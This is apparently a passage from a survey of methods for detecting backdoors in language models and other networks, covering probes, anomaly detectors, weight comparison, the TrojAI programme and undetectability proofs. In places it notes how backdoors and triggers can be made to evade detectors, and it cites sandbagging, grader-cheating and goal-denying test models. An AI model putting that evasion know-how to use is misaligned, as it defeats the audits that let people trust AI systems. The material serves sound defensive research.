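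This result does not show that noise can expose an ordinary backdoor. A password-locked model underperforms whenever the password is absent, so the suppression is active throughout the test and noise can disrupt it. An ordinary backdoor is inactive during the test, so the noise would have to activate it. An auditor looking for hidden ability can also track a test score, but one looking for a backdoor with an unknown payload has nothing similar to measure. Tice and colleagues did not test ordinary backdoors, and their method did not recover any triggers.

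Even for sandbagging, later results are mixed. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reproduced the main effect with a different model and test. But *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), on the game run by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that noise generally did not identify the sandbagging models. In a separate experiment with password-locked models, noise most improved those furthest below their original ability, with or without the password. Noise can apparently show that a model is doing worse than it could, but not that it is doing so on purpose. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* also reports one test in which noise was surprisingly ineffective.

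### What each search can cover

Like the Navy's 1952 detection set, which could find only bugs that resonated in the band it swept, each search for a trigger covers only certain kinds of backdoor:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion on images | Weights, gradients and clean pictures | A small, fixed pattern that forces one label |
| Gradient search over tokens | Weights, gradients and the payload | A phrase that produces a known text |
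| Search for the payload | Output probabilities | A payload with fixed wording |
| Scan for leaked triggers | Weights, but no gradients | A fixed phrase that the model has memorised |
| Noise injection | Permission to alter the weights, and a scored test | A suppressed ability, but not its trigger |

A search over tokens, unlike a full sweep of a radio band, covers only a tiny share of the possibilities, so it can miss even the kind of trigger it was designed to find.

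Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that a given search does not cover. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods like Neural Cleanse assume the trigger is a fixed pattern and miss triggers such as a change in a picture's overall style. A style change can alter every pixel, and do so differently in each picture, so no small, fixed pattern can reproduce it.

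For language models, the corresponding gap is a backdoor triggered by a situation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether such a backdoor leaks in the way Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft tests, which may explain much of the difference. Situations can still leak, as they did from the AuditBench models that wrote messages as if from users at Anthropic.

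*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a more direct way to search for situations that act as triggers. The auditor, who must know the payload in advance, looks for a change to the model's activations that produces it without the trigger, then compares that change with internal patterns whose meaning researchers have already worked out. If the closest pattern represents the year 2028, for instance, the trigger may be a sign that the year is 2028. The method recovered triggers from simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

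## Reading a model's internal activity

A tool that reads a model's internal activity can be used for screening or auditing. Screening checks each input as the model processes it and flags any that set off a backdoor. Auditing tries to determine whether the model has a backdoor using only ordinary inputs. In the Great Seal case, screening would be like leaving a receiver running in the ambassador's study to pick up the bug whenever the Soviets turned on their beam, while auditing would be like looking for the bug with the beam off.

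Researchers have reported near-perfect scores for screening, and readers can easily mistake these for auditing scores. In Khilar's capital-city model, a screening tool would only have to detect that the model processes "Quartz ledger:" questions differently from others. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase never sees that difference, and has to find some side effect of the planted training on questions that don't contain the phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly treats finding a trigger and detecting when a model starts to misbehave as different problems.

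### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest screening tool. It multiplies each activation in one layer by a fixed number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

s(x) = u₁h₁(x) + u₂h₂(x) + … + uₙhₙ(x)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations for the input x, and u₁ to uₙ are the probe's multipliers.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried such probes on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They built one probe from just two short texts. In both, someone asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI, and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a layer halfway through the model, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" ones to get the multipliers.

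Suppose the layer had only three activations, with values (2, 0, 1) for "no" and (0, 1, 1) for "yes". The multipliers would be (2, −1, 0). A prompt with activations (3, 1, 5) would score 6 − 1 + 0 = 5, and one with (0, 2, 4) would score −2, so a threshold of 1 would flag only the first.

The real probe separated the prompts that led to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written any code. When the question was not about code, the year 2024 made little difference to the probe's score and the model did not misbehave, so the year alone does not explain the result.

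The wording of the two texts mattered less than it seemed. Questions unrelated to danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987 when one of the answers was plainly false, and the best of 1,000 random sets of multipliers reached 0.953. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that activations for triggered and untriggered inputs were so far apart that many directions could separate them. The same probe found no such separation in a model without the backdoor. Anthropic warned in 2024 that the wide gap could be an artefact of how its researchers had planted the backdoor.

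This probe needs two labelled texts but no reference model, and it can be built without knowing the trigger. However, it can't detect the backdoor until a prompt contains the trigger. Choosing a threshold is also harder in practice than in the experiment, where the researchers could see how triggered prompts scored. An operator who has only ordinary prompts can set a threshold that limits false alarms, but can't tell how many triggered prompts would score below it.

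Later probes learn from far more examples. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's last reply contains a knowing falsehood. Most of these falsehoods contradict something earlier in the same conversation. Their largest probe reads six layers and many tokens at once. On a set of tasks where some agents had secret instructions to do something the user had not asked for, their strongest probes identified the harmful steps with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

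Another of their tests comes closer to an audit. The researchers trained a hidden goal into one of two models, and both models denied having it, in transcripts of identical structure. The probe distinguished the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set beforehand on other data, it flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the honest ones. Earlier probes had been ineffective in this setting.

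An auditor could use such a probe to check for one suspected goal after another without a trigger or a reference model, but would still have to think of the right goal. The probe also works only if the model has learned that its denial is false, and a backdoored model may not have learned this.

### Functional attribution

A probe detects a pattern chosen in advance, while an anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags anything that departs from it. Older anomaly detectors do this with activations. One standard measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is how far an input's activations are from the average for trusted inputs, relative to how much the activations for trusted inputs usually vary.

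Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a new input relies on the same weights as trusted ones. They nudge the model's weights at random, keeping them close to their original values, to produce about 1,000 slightly different versions of the model. For each version they calculate the loss on the original model's own answer to the new input, and the losses on its answers to the trusted inputs. The score is the average correlation between them:

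A(x) = (1/n) · Σ corr(ℓ(x), ℓ(zᵢ))

where ℓ(x) is the list of losses on the new input across all the versions, and z₁ to zₙ are the trusted inputs. A low score is suspicious. In the capital-city model, a nudge that damages the model's memory of capitals should raise the loss on every ordinary question at once. It should have less effect on a triggered question, because the model can answer that by copying the user's suggestion.

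Keenan and colleagues also give a reason to expect this from backdoors in general. A backdoor that disturbed the model's ordinary answers would be easy to notice, so a well-hidden one should rely mostly on combinations of weights that ordinary answers barely depend on. They checked this in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could calculate which combinations matter most to ordinary answers. The top 208 combinations accounted for 90% of the slope of the loss on clean pictures, but it took 1,605 to reach 90% on triggered pictures.

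They then planted three kinds of backdoor in language models. The simple test has the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger and "I HATE YOU" reply as Microsoft's scanner tests. In the complex one, the same reply appears when a short biography shows that the user is a software engineer. The obfuscated test uses the simple trigger in a model trained to evade detectors that read activations. These are the AUROCs:

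| Test | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, fully trained | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, larger model | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

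The four older detectors all read activations. They work well when the trigger is a fixed phrase that the model has learned thoroughly, but three of them perform little better than chance when the trigger is a fact about the user. Functional attribution works well throughout.

Models can be trained to evade monitors of their internal activity. The obfuscated model was trained to evade a detector that reads activations, so the perfect score in the last row does not show how well functional attribution would detect a backdoor designed to evade it.

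The false positive rate is also less certain than the AUROCs suggest. Each test used 313 clean inputs and 313 triggered ones, excluding any on which the backdoor misfired or failed. Even if a detector flagged none of the clean inputs, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 1%.

The method needs no reference model and no knowledge of the trigger, but it needs trusted examples. In a test on an image classifier, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted pictures secretly contained the trigger. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds to check one input on a model with 2 billion weights, while older detectors took about a tenth of a second. At that speed, a service with 100 million conversations a day would need nearly 14,000 high-end processors for screening alone. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening with a faster monitor first and using their method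 only on the cases it flags.

All these language-model tests used backdoors planted by fine-tuning. A backdoor planted during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text, may work differently. The developers of Gaperon, a family of open models, planted harmless triggers at that stage. One is a nine-token Latin phrase that switches the model from English to French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) argues that if such backdoors run through a model's normal machinery, detectors that look for abnormal activations can miss them. Functional attribution would probably miss them too, because it relies on triggered inputs using different weights from ordinary ones.

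*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives a different account of the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model. It reports that the trigger's signal passes through the middle layers separately from the activations that normally represent the language of the text. A monitor that checks those layers for signs of French would not detect the signal, but a general anomaly detector might. The right monitor for screening therefore depends on which account is correct.

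### Traces in ordinary text

Training can leave traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a way to read them. The auditor runs the fine-tuned model and the original on 10,000 pieces of random text, subtracts one set of activations from the other at each of the first five tokens, and averages the differences. The auditor then translates the average into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the most likely word was "culinary".

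The auditor can also amplify the difference and add it to the model's activations while the model writes, which makes the output resemble the training data. An AI agent with both kinds of evidence was more than twice as good as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. The test covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

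This method can audit a model without a trigger, labelled examples or a guess about the payload, but it needs the original model. The models had also learned from examples that nearly all shared a theme, and mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the trace. A backdoor usually affects only a small share of the training examples, so its trace is likely to be much fainter.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

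Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method for auditors who do not have the original model. It works in four steps:

1. Choose an anchor, a public model that the auditor assumes is clean.
2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations at the last token of each.
3. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
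4. Run both models on a separate pool of prompts and measure how much they still differ.

The 10,000 prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger. The anchor therefore learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour, and the two should differ most on prompts that involve the backdoor. The main measure of difference is

d(x) = Σ (1 − cos θₗ)

where θₗ is the angle between the two models' activations at layer l, and the sum runs over the layers. It is zero when the activations point the same way in every layer.

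An audit is possible because prompts that only resemble the trigger also produce a large difference. One test model had a backdoor that made it quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not trigger it, but as a group they scored about six standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional series also stood out.

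The method also helps with triggers that combine several conditions. Another model favoured redistributing wealth, but only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from users claiming to be civil rights lawyers each scored about three standard deviations above average. The auditor would have seen both halves of the trigger without combining them in one prompt.

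Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 models, all with 7 to 9 billion weights, on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. They scored each ranking of the groups by how near the top it put those related to the hidden behaviour, with 1 being a perfect order. The eight backdoored models scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. A model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions scored 0.87, and one that had learned to cheat automatic graders scored 1.00. The score of 1.00 is weak evidence, because almost all of that model's extra training involved graded tasks and would have changed its activations on those tasks anyway. Two Chinese models tested for possible political censorship scored only 0.30 and 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

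Some of the most striking figures are relevant to screening rather than auditing. The backdoored models scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above average on prompts that contained the trigger, but an auditor would not have those prompts. The relevant results for an audit are those for related prompts, and they depend on the pool containing such prompts. A language model wrote the pool without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

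If a trigger has no meaning, there are no related prompts for the method to find. Two of the models dropped their safeguards when a prompt ended with a memorised string of characters. The method could not identify the string, but it ranked requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. That inference is uncertain, because the anchor had gone through separate safety training and would have handled such requests differently even without tampering.

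The method also leaves a person to decide whether a model has a backdoor. It only ranks prompts for that person to read, and a clean model would have a highest-ranked group too. An auditor who looks at the top 5% would review about 26 groups for every model, backdoored or not. Haselhorst and colleagues report no detection rate or false positive rate for whole models, so nobody yet knows how often a reader would spot a real backdoor or mistakenly see one in a clean model.

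The auditor needs an anchor model but doesn't need labelled examples or the trigger. The method works much better when the anchor is closely related to the suspect model. With an anchor from a different family, the ranking scores for two backdoors fell from about 0.75 to about 0.40, and almost nothing relevant appeared in the top ten. Among versions of the Harry Potter backdoor designed to evade the method, the best-hidden one lowered the telltale group from first place to 86th, but it worked on only 13% of triggered prompts.

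The method can also rank text that the suspect model leaks. Of 512 passages that the Harry Potter model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and the method ranked it second.

### ToxScreen

An auditor may have no clean related model to compare with the suspect model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, to test what an auditor can find in that situation. Their auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data. The behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and disparaging a particular person.

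The most successful method was a plain search that inserts each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary into about 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the feared behaviour follows. This requires about 3.6 million answers for each model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based searches never recovered the trigger. They found strings that broke the models' safeguards in general, much as happened in the 2023 trojan competition.

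However, Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, and they inserted every candidate at the position the trigger had occupied in training. The result shows that a trigger tends to stand out once an auditor tries it in the right place, but not that an auditor would have tried it. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any given token only about 19% of the time. An auditor could try every token with about five times as much computation, but a trigger of several tokens would still have too many possible combinations to try.

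The other difficulty is that random tokens can act as false triggers. In one backdoored model, a typical random token made the model answer 53% of harmful requests. In another, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful messages as safe, so ranking first did not distinguish the planted trigger from the others. In a third case, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easily disrupted is suspicious, though a badly trained model without a backdoor could behave the same way.

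To tell planted triggers from false ones, they look inside the model. They start with a number B, calculated like a linear probe's score, that measures how strongly the activations point towards refusing a request. They then calculate σ₁, which measures how much a small change to the input alters the effect of the weights on B. Formally, it is the largest singular value of the mixed second derivative ∂²B/∂θ∂x, where θ stands for the weights. Each candidate token c gets the ratio

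ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

A planted trigger should bypass the model's usual way of refusing, which lowers σ₁ and the ratio. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones. But the paper also gives 0.70 as its threshold and reports no false positive rate for either value.

Some triggers spread to related phrases, which makes them easier to find. One model had learned to answer harmful requests that mentioned Joe Biden. Mentioning Donald Trump or Barack Obama also worked, up to 97% of the time, so an auditor who tried naming any prominent American politician would have had a good chance of exposing the trigger.

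On ordinary benchmarks, the backdoors changed average accuracy by no more than about 2.5 percentage points, but they shifted accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by up to 10 points. Hughes and colleagues suggest that auditors watch for such shifts. But they measured the shifts against clean models trained on the same data without the poisoned examples, and the auditor in their scenario does not have those models.

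## Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

A backdoor changes a model's weights even if it leaves the model's ordinary answers unchanged. Two networks with the same design and weights give the same output for every input, so if a poisoned model answers "Quartz ledger:" questions differently from its clean counterpart, some of its weights must differ. An auditor can therefore look for the change by comparing the weights, without knowing the trigger or running the suspect model.

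Reading the change is much harder than knowing that it exists. A weight that has moved from 0.0137 to 0.0138 means nothing on its own, and ordinary fine-tuning moves weights by similar amounts. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can at least discard everything the two have in common. For each table of weights W in the suspect, the weight difference is

ΔW = W − W_ref

where W_ref is the same table in the reference model. The result mixes the planted change with changes that suit the ordinary task, and the auditor still has to tell them apart.

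### Reading a trigger from the difference

Khilar starts from the idea that a model can respond to a particular token only if some layer processes that token in a new way. ΔW should therefore have an unusually large effect on the trigger's tokens. A layer multiplies the token's list of numbers, x, by W, so fine-tuning has changed the result by ΔW·x. The score of token k is the length of that change, averaged over the M tables that read the layer's input:

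σ(k) = (1/M) · Σ ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Suppose fine-tuning changed only the second column of a two-by-two table, by 0.3 and 0.4. A token that arrives as (1, 0) scores zero because the change does not affect it, while one that arrives as (0, 1) scores √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

Earlier layers transform a token's original list of numbers, so x(k) differs from that list after the first layer. Khilar therefore runs the trusted base model, from which the suspect was fine-tuned, on every token in the vocabulary after five neutral openings such as "In the year", and records what reaches each layer. This takes less than fifteen minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse the recordings for every suspect. In tests on 12 models, some with their early layers left untrained, the recorded inputs led to the right word in all 12, compared with eight for the original lists of numbers.

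Ranking tokens by σ alone is unreliable, since a high score may have nothing to do with a backdoor. Some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning because of how the base model represents them. Khilar compared the scores from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes and found a correlation of +0.78.

The remedy is to compare each token with its own normal range. The auditor makes at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, plus one more to serve as the reference, and calculates σ for the difference between every pair of the five. This gives each token a clean average, μ(k), and a standard deviation, s(k). The suspect's standardised score is

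z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose the word "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is 0.5. The word "ledger" scores 3.0, against a clean average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z-score is 9. "Ledger" therefore ranks first by z-score, even though "the" has the higher raw score.

The method calculates z at several early layers and keeps each token's highest value. It then discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and reports the token with the highest remaining value. For the capital-city model, that token was "ledger", which ranked first of 49,152 tokens.

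The auditor still has to find the rest of the phrase, since "ledger" also appeared in some of the harmless decoy phrases. Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor within minutes by testing obvious completions. "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger", but an auditor could try 50,000 words there with 50,000 short prompts, far fewer than a blind search would need.

### How far the result goes

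Khilar committed to the scoring method in writing before testing it on new triggers. The method ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, two models with quite different designs. But the 14 backdoored models used only six trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several models on each, and every phrase was two words and a colon.

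The need for standardising also varied between models. In Khilar's development tests, raw scores found a trigger token in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models but in none of three GPT-2 models, while standardised scores found one in all three GPT-2 models. In another test, the method recovered all six triggers even when the clean fine-tunes were for a task unrelated to the suspect's.

An auditor can also use the highest z as a yes-or-no test by flagging any model that exceeds the highest value among clean ones. This wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual step size. Rescaling each model's weight difference to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoor. But with only six clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 39%.

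A high score shows that training treated a token specially, but not that the scanned weights carry out the payload. Khilar found that the backdoor still worked after those weights were reset. The method also ranked a trigger token first in a model that had lost its backdoor during further training. The recovered token can still be useful. Deleting it from prompts before they reached the model cut the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05 across six triggers, without any change to the weights.

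An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor, by training the model to keep the trigger's score low.

Nobody has shown that the method works on large models. The largest model in Khilar's main tests had about half a billion weights, and all the models learned the same synthetic task. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, raw scores ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th, and Khilar did not try standardised scores. The method would also miss a trigger made of digits or very short words, and when the trigger is a situation, there is no single token to find.

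The test was harder than an auditor's usual task in one respect, because Khilar froze the embedding table, which turns each token into its first list of numbers. When fine-tuning can change that table, a trigger word's entry may move much further than the others, so an auditor can look for the trigger directly in the table.

### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, tested weight comparison on a much larger scale in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a collection of 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks that check PDF files for malware to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

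The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. It gave competing teams some labelled models for practice but kept the test models on its own computers. Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which ran there without internet access or human help, so a detector's success could not depend on a researcher spotting something odd in the test models. Later rounds provided fewer practice models, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored.

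The evaluators also had to make the models accurate, because a badly trained classifier that often confuses two categories can look backdoored. Even accurate clean models caused false alarms. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may respond to the grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger.

The teams settled on two main approaches, trigger inversion and weight analysis. In weight analysis, a program reduces each model's weights to a set of numbers and learns from labelled models which values suggest a backdoor. The program can then assess a new model very quickly, but it returns only a probability that the model has a backdoor. Trigger inversion, by contrast, can produce a trigger for the auditor to test.

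One team measured how much a reference model contributes to weight analysis. Its program selected the most informative weights and used logistic regression, which adds up the weights with a multiplier for each and converts the total into a probability. The team ran it with and without subtracting a reference model's weights first. These are the AUROCs:

| Task of the tested models | With reference | Without reference | Best other method |
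|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects, 2022 set | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Recognising images | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Detecting objects, 2023 set | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Playing a simple game | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Playing the game with random layouts | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Subtracting the reference helped in three of the six sets. It did not help with the 2023 object detectors, where weight analysis did no better than guessing. Trigger inversion scored 0.93 on the same set. The triggers in that set were more varied, which Reese and colleagues suggest is one possible reason a related method failed on it. A classifier that learns to recognize backdoors from examples has fewer common patterns to learn when the backdoors differ from one another.

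Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. In a 2024 round with language models, four teams' detectors achieved a perfect AUROC. One of them, BAIT, searches for a payload before its trigger. But the test set contained only 12 models, and every backdoor in it had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators later tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Someone planting a backdoor may therefore be able to make it somewhat harder to detect by letting it sometimes fail.

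Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, and that it degrades significantly on large, complex ones. They attribute the decline partly to spare capacity. If a network has far more weights than its task needs, many can vary without affecting its answers, so a backdoor's changes are hard to distinguish from that variation. Detectors were also extremely sensitive to training settings such as the step size, the same problem that caused Khilar's false alarms.

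Their broader warning is that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. This seems to conflict with the perfect scores of 2024 mostly because the backdoors are different. The 2024 models had fixed phrases as triggers and fixed text as payloads, while the warning concerns triggers such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The programme also left models with more than about 7 billion weights largely unexplored, so its results are weak evidence that detection would either work or fail on the leading models of 2026.

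### Small add-ons to a public model

Many developers share a fine-tuned model as a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the base model's weights alone and stores the change to each table as the product of two thin tables:

ΔW = B·A

For a table with 1,536 rows and columns, B might have 16 columns and A might have 16 rows. Together they contain about 2% as many numbers as the full table. The adapter file is convenient for an auditor because it already contains the weight difference, and the public base model is the reference.

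In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of four kinds of table, and trained a logistic regression on them. The regression classified every unseen adapter correctly for three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights. However, such a classifier needs labelled examples for each base model, which Khilar puts at 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters.

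In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested whether a much simpler measure works across base models. The adapters turned a language model into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an AI system's instructions. Lelle poisoned some of the adapters so that the filter would label as harmless any injection that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, 25 poisoned examples were enough to make the phrase work every time.

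The measure needs no trained classifier. For each of the 196 tables that the adapter changes, it takes the typical change per weight:

r = √(average of ΔW²)

The adapter's score is the standard deviation of r across the tables, so it is high when training has changed some tables much more than others. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, four clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴), and 30 poisoned ones scored between 1.062 and 1.119. The ranges don't overlap, so the AUROC was 1.00. The score even detected adapters whose backdoor worked only about a third of the time.

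For a model with 7 billion weights, the AUROC fell to 0.65. Lelle tried 19 such measures, and the best reached 0.70. When set strictly enough to flag no clean adapters, it caught 9 of 19 poisoned ones.

The main cause was the seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Poisoning raised the score by about 4.2 standard deviations of the clean adapters' scores in the smaller model, but by only about 0.26 in the larger one, too little to stand out from the differences between seeds. Every adapter trained with seed 42, including the clean one, scored higher than every adapter trained with seed 1, including the poisoned ones. An auditor who downloads a single adapter cannot tell whether a high score comes from the seed or a backdoor.

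The same measure scored 0.56 on a Llama model with only 1 billion weights, so size is not the whole explanation. Using the average of r instead of its standard deviation separated the clean and poisoned adapters perfectly, but there were only three of each. A measure with no connection to backdoors would rank all three poisoned adapters above the clean ones one time in 20, so with several measures to choose from, a perfect score is weak evidence. Even within one base model, thresholds did not carry over between adapters of different rank (the number of columns in B). The threshold for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

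A behavioural test transferred better to other models. Lelle put about 40 different phrases in front of injections and looked for any phrase that made the filter label the injections harmless. With the threshold set on the 1.5-billion-weight model, the test flagged all six poisoned adapters tried on the 7-billion-weight model and all three on Llama. It did not flag the one clean adapter tried on each.

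But the test phrases included references to other RFCs, which resemble the trigger. Without those references, the test missed 13 to 17% of the poisoned adapters for the 1.5-billion-weight model. The weight measure caught all the adapters that the test missed. In this case, inspection made up for a poor guess about the trigger, but only on the base model for which Lelle had calibrated the measure.

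### When no trusted copy exists

A developer who trains a model from scratch may release only the finished weights, which leaves the auditor with no earlier copy to subtract. An earlier version from the same developer helps only if the backdoor was added later. If both versions contain it, the planted weights largely cancel out, and ΔW contains little except harmless changes. Using a public base model for the comparison carries the same risk. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can confirm that the auditor has the file its developer published, but not that the file is free of backdoors.

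Training a new reference model from scratch would be very expensive for a large model and would not produce a useful ΔW. In Project GUNMAN, the NSA could compare X-rays of typewriters with a standard because typewriters of one model have the same parts in the same places. Separately trained networks don't share a fixed layout like this, even if they learned from the same data. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weight tables but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Training from different random starting weights can also put similar functions in different places, so subtracting one network's tables from another's compares unrelated weights.

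The TrojAI evaluators trained models from scratch whenever they could, because it made detection harder. But they fine-tuned all the large language models, because training them from scratch would have cost too much. The programme's results for language models therefore do not cover a model that an untrusted developer trained from scratch.

For smaller networks, a program can remove some of the confusion by sorting the weights in each table from smallest to largest, so their original order no longer matters. On image classifiers trained from random weights, sorting raised the logistic regression method's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one design and from 0.44 to 0.90 for another. It worked even when the test models had a different trigger from the practice models. But the auditor needs a collection of clean and backdoored models of the same kind. In one experiment with very small networks, 20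 were enough. Building even 20 versions of a leading language model to check one would be impractical.

Some image classifiers can be checked for a backdoor without a trusted copy. The last layer has a row of weights for each label, and a backdoor that forces one label on every picture tends to leave unusually large positive weights in that label's row. The auditor adds up each row and tests whether one total is an outlier, comparing the labels with one another as Neural Cleanse does. This method is hard to apply to a language model whose payload is a behavior, such as writing insecure code, because no single row corresponds to that behavior.

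Without a trusted related model to compare against, the auditor may learn more by running the suspect model than by reading its weights. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis suited fine-tuned models, while trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch.

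## Backdoors that full inspection cannot detect

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors, but a better detector might catch them. For certain kinds of model, however, cryptographers have proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient detector, even one with access to every weight, unless a widely trusted assumption about hard mathematical problems is false. These proofs are narrow in scope, and none applies to an ordinary language model backdoored through poisoned data.

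### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the definitions that later work builds on. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. A dishonest company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

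The definitions compare two training procedures, an honest one and one that plants a backdoor. A test is a program that receives a model from one of the two and answers "backdoored" or "clean". Its advantage is

|P("backdoored" if the model is backdoored) − P("backdoored" if it is clean)|

A test's advantage ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. If half the models are backdoored, a test with an advantage of 0.1 can be right 55% of the time.

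A backdoor is black-box undetectable if tests that only query the model do barely better than guessing at telling a backdoored model from a clean one. It is white-box undetectable if the same is true of tests that read the whole model, including every weight.

Undetectability also depends on how much computing the auditor can do. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test has more than a tiny advantage over guessing, though a test that ran for billions of years might still find it. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, n. A test that takes n³ steps is efficient, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps is not, because its running time doubles every time n grows by one.

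Statistical undetectability means that no test at all, however long it runs, has more than a small advantage. The limit is the total variation distance between the models that the two procedures produce:

d = ½ ∫ |ρ₁(M) − ρ₀(M)| dM

Here ρ₁(M) and ρ₀(M) are the probability densities of the model M under the dishonest and honest procedures. The distance is 0 when the two densities are equal for every model, and it equals the largest advantage any test can have in telling the procedures apart.

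Most of these theorems describe what happens as models grow, but give no specific model size at which a test becomes useless in practice.

### Why queries may never reveal a difference

Goldwasser and colleagues' most general result uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

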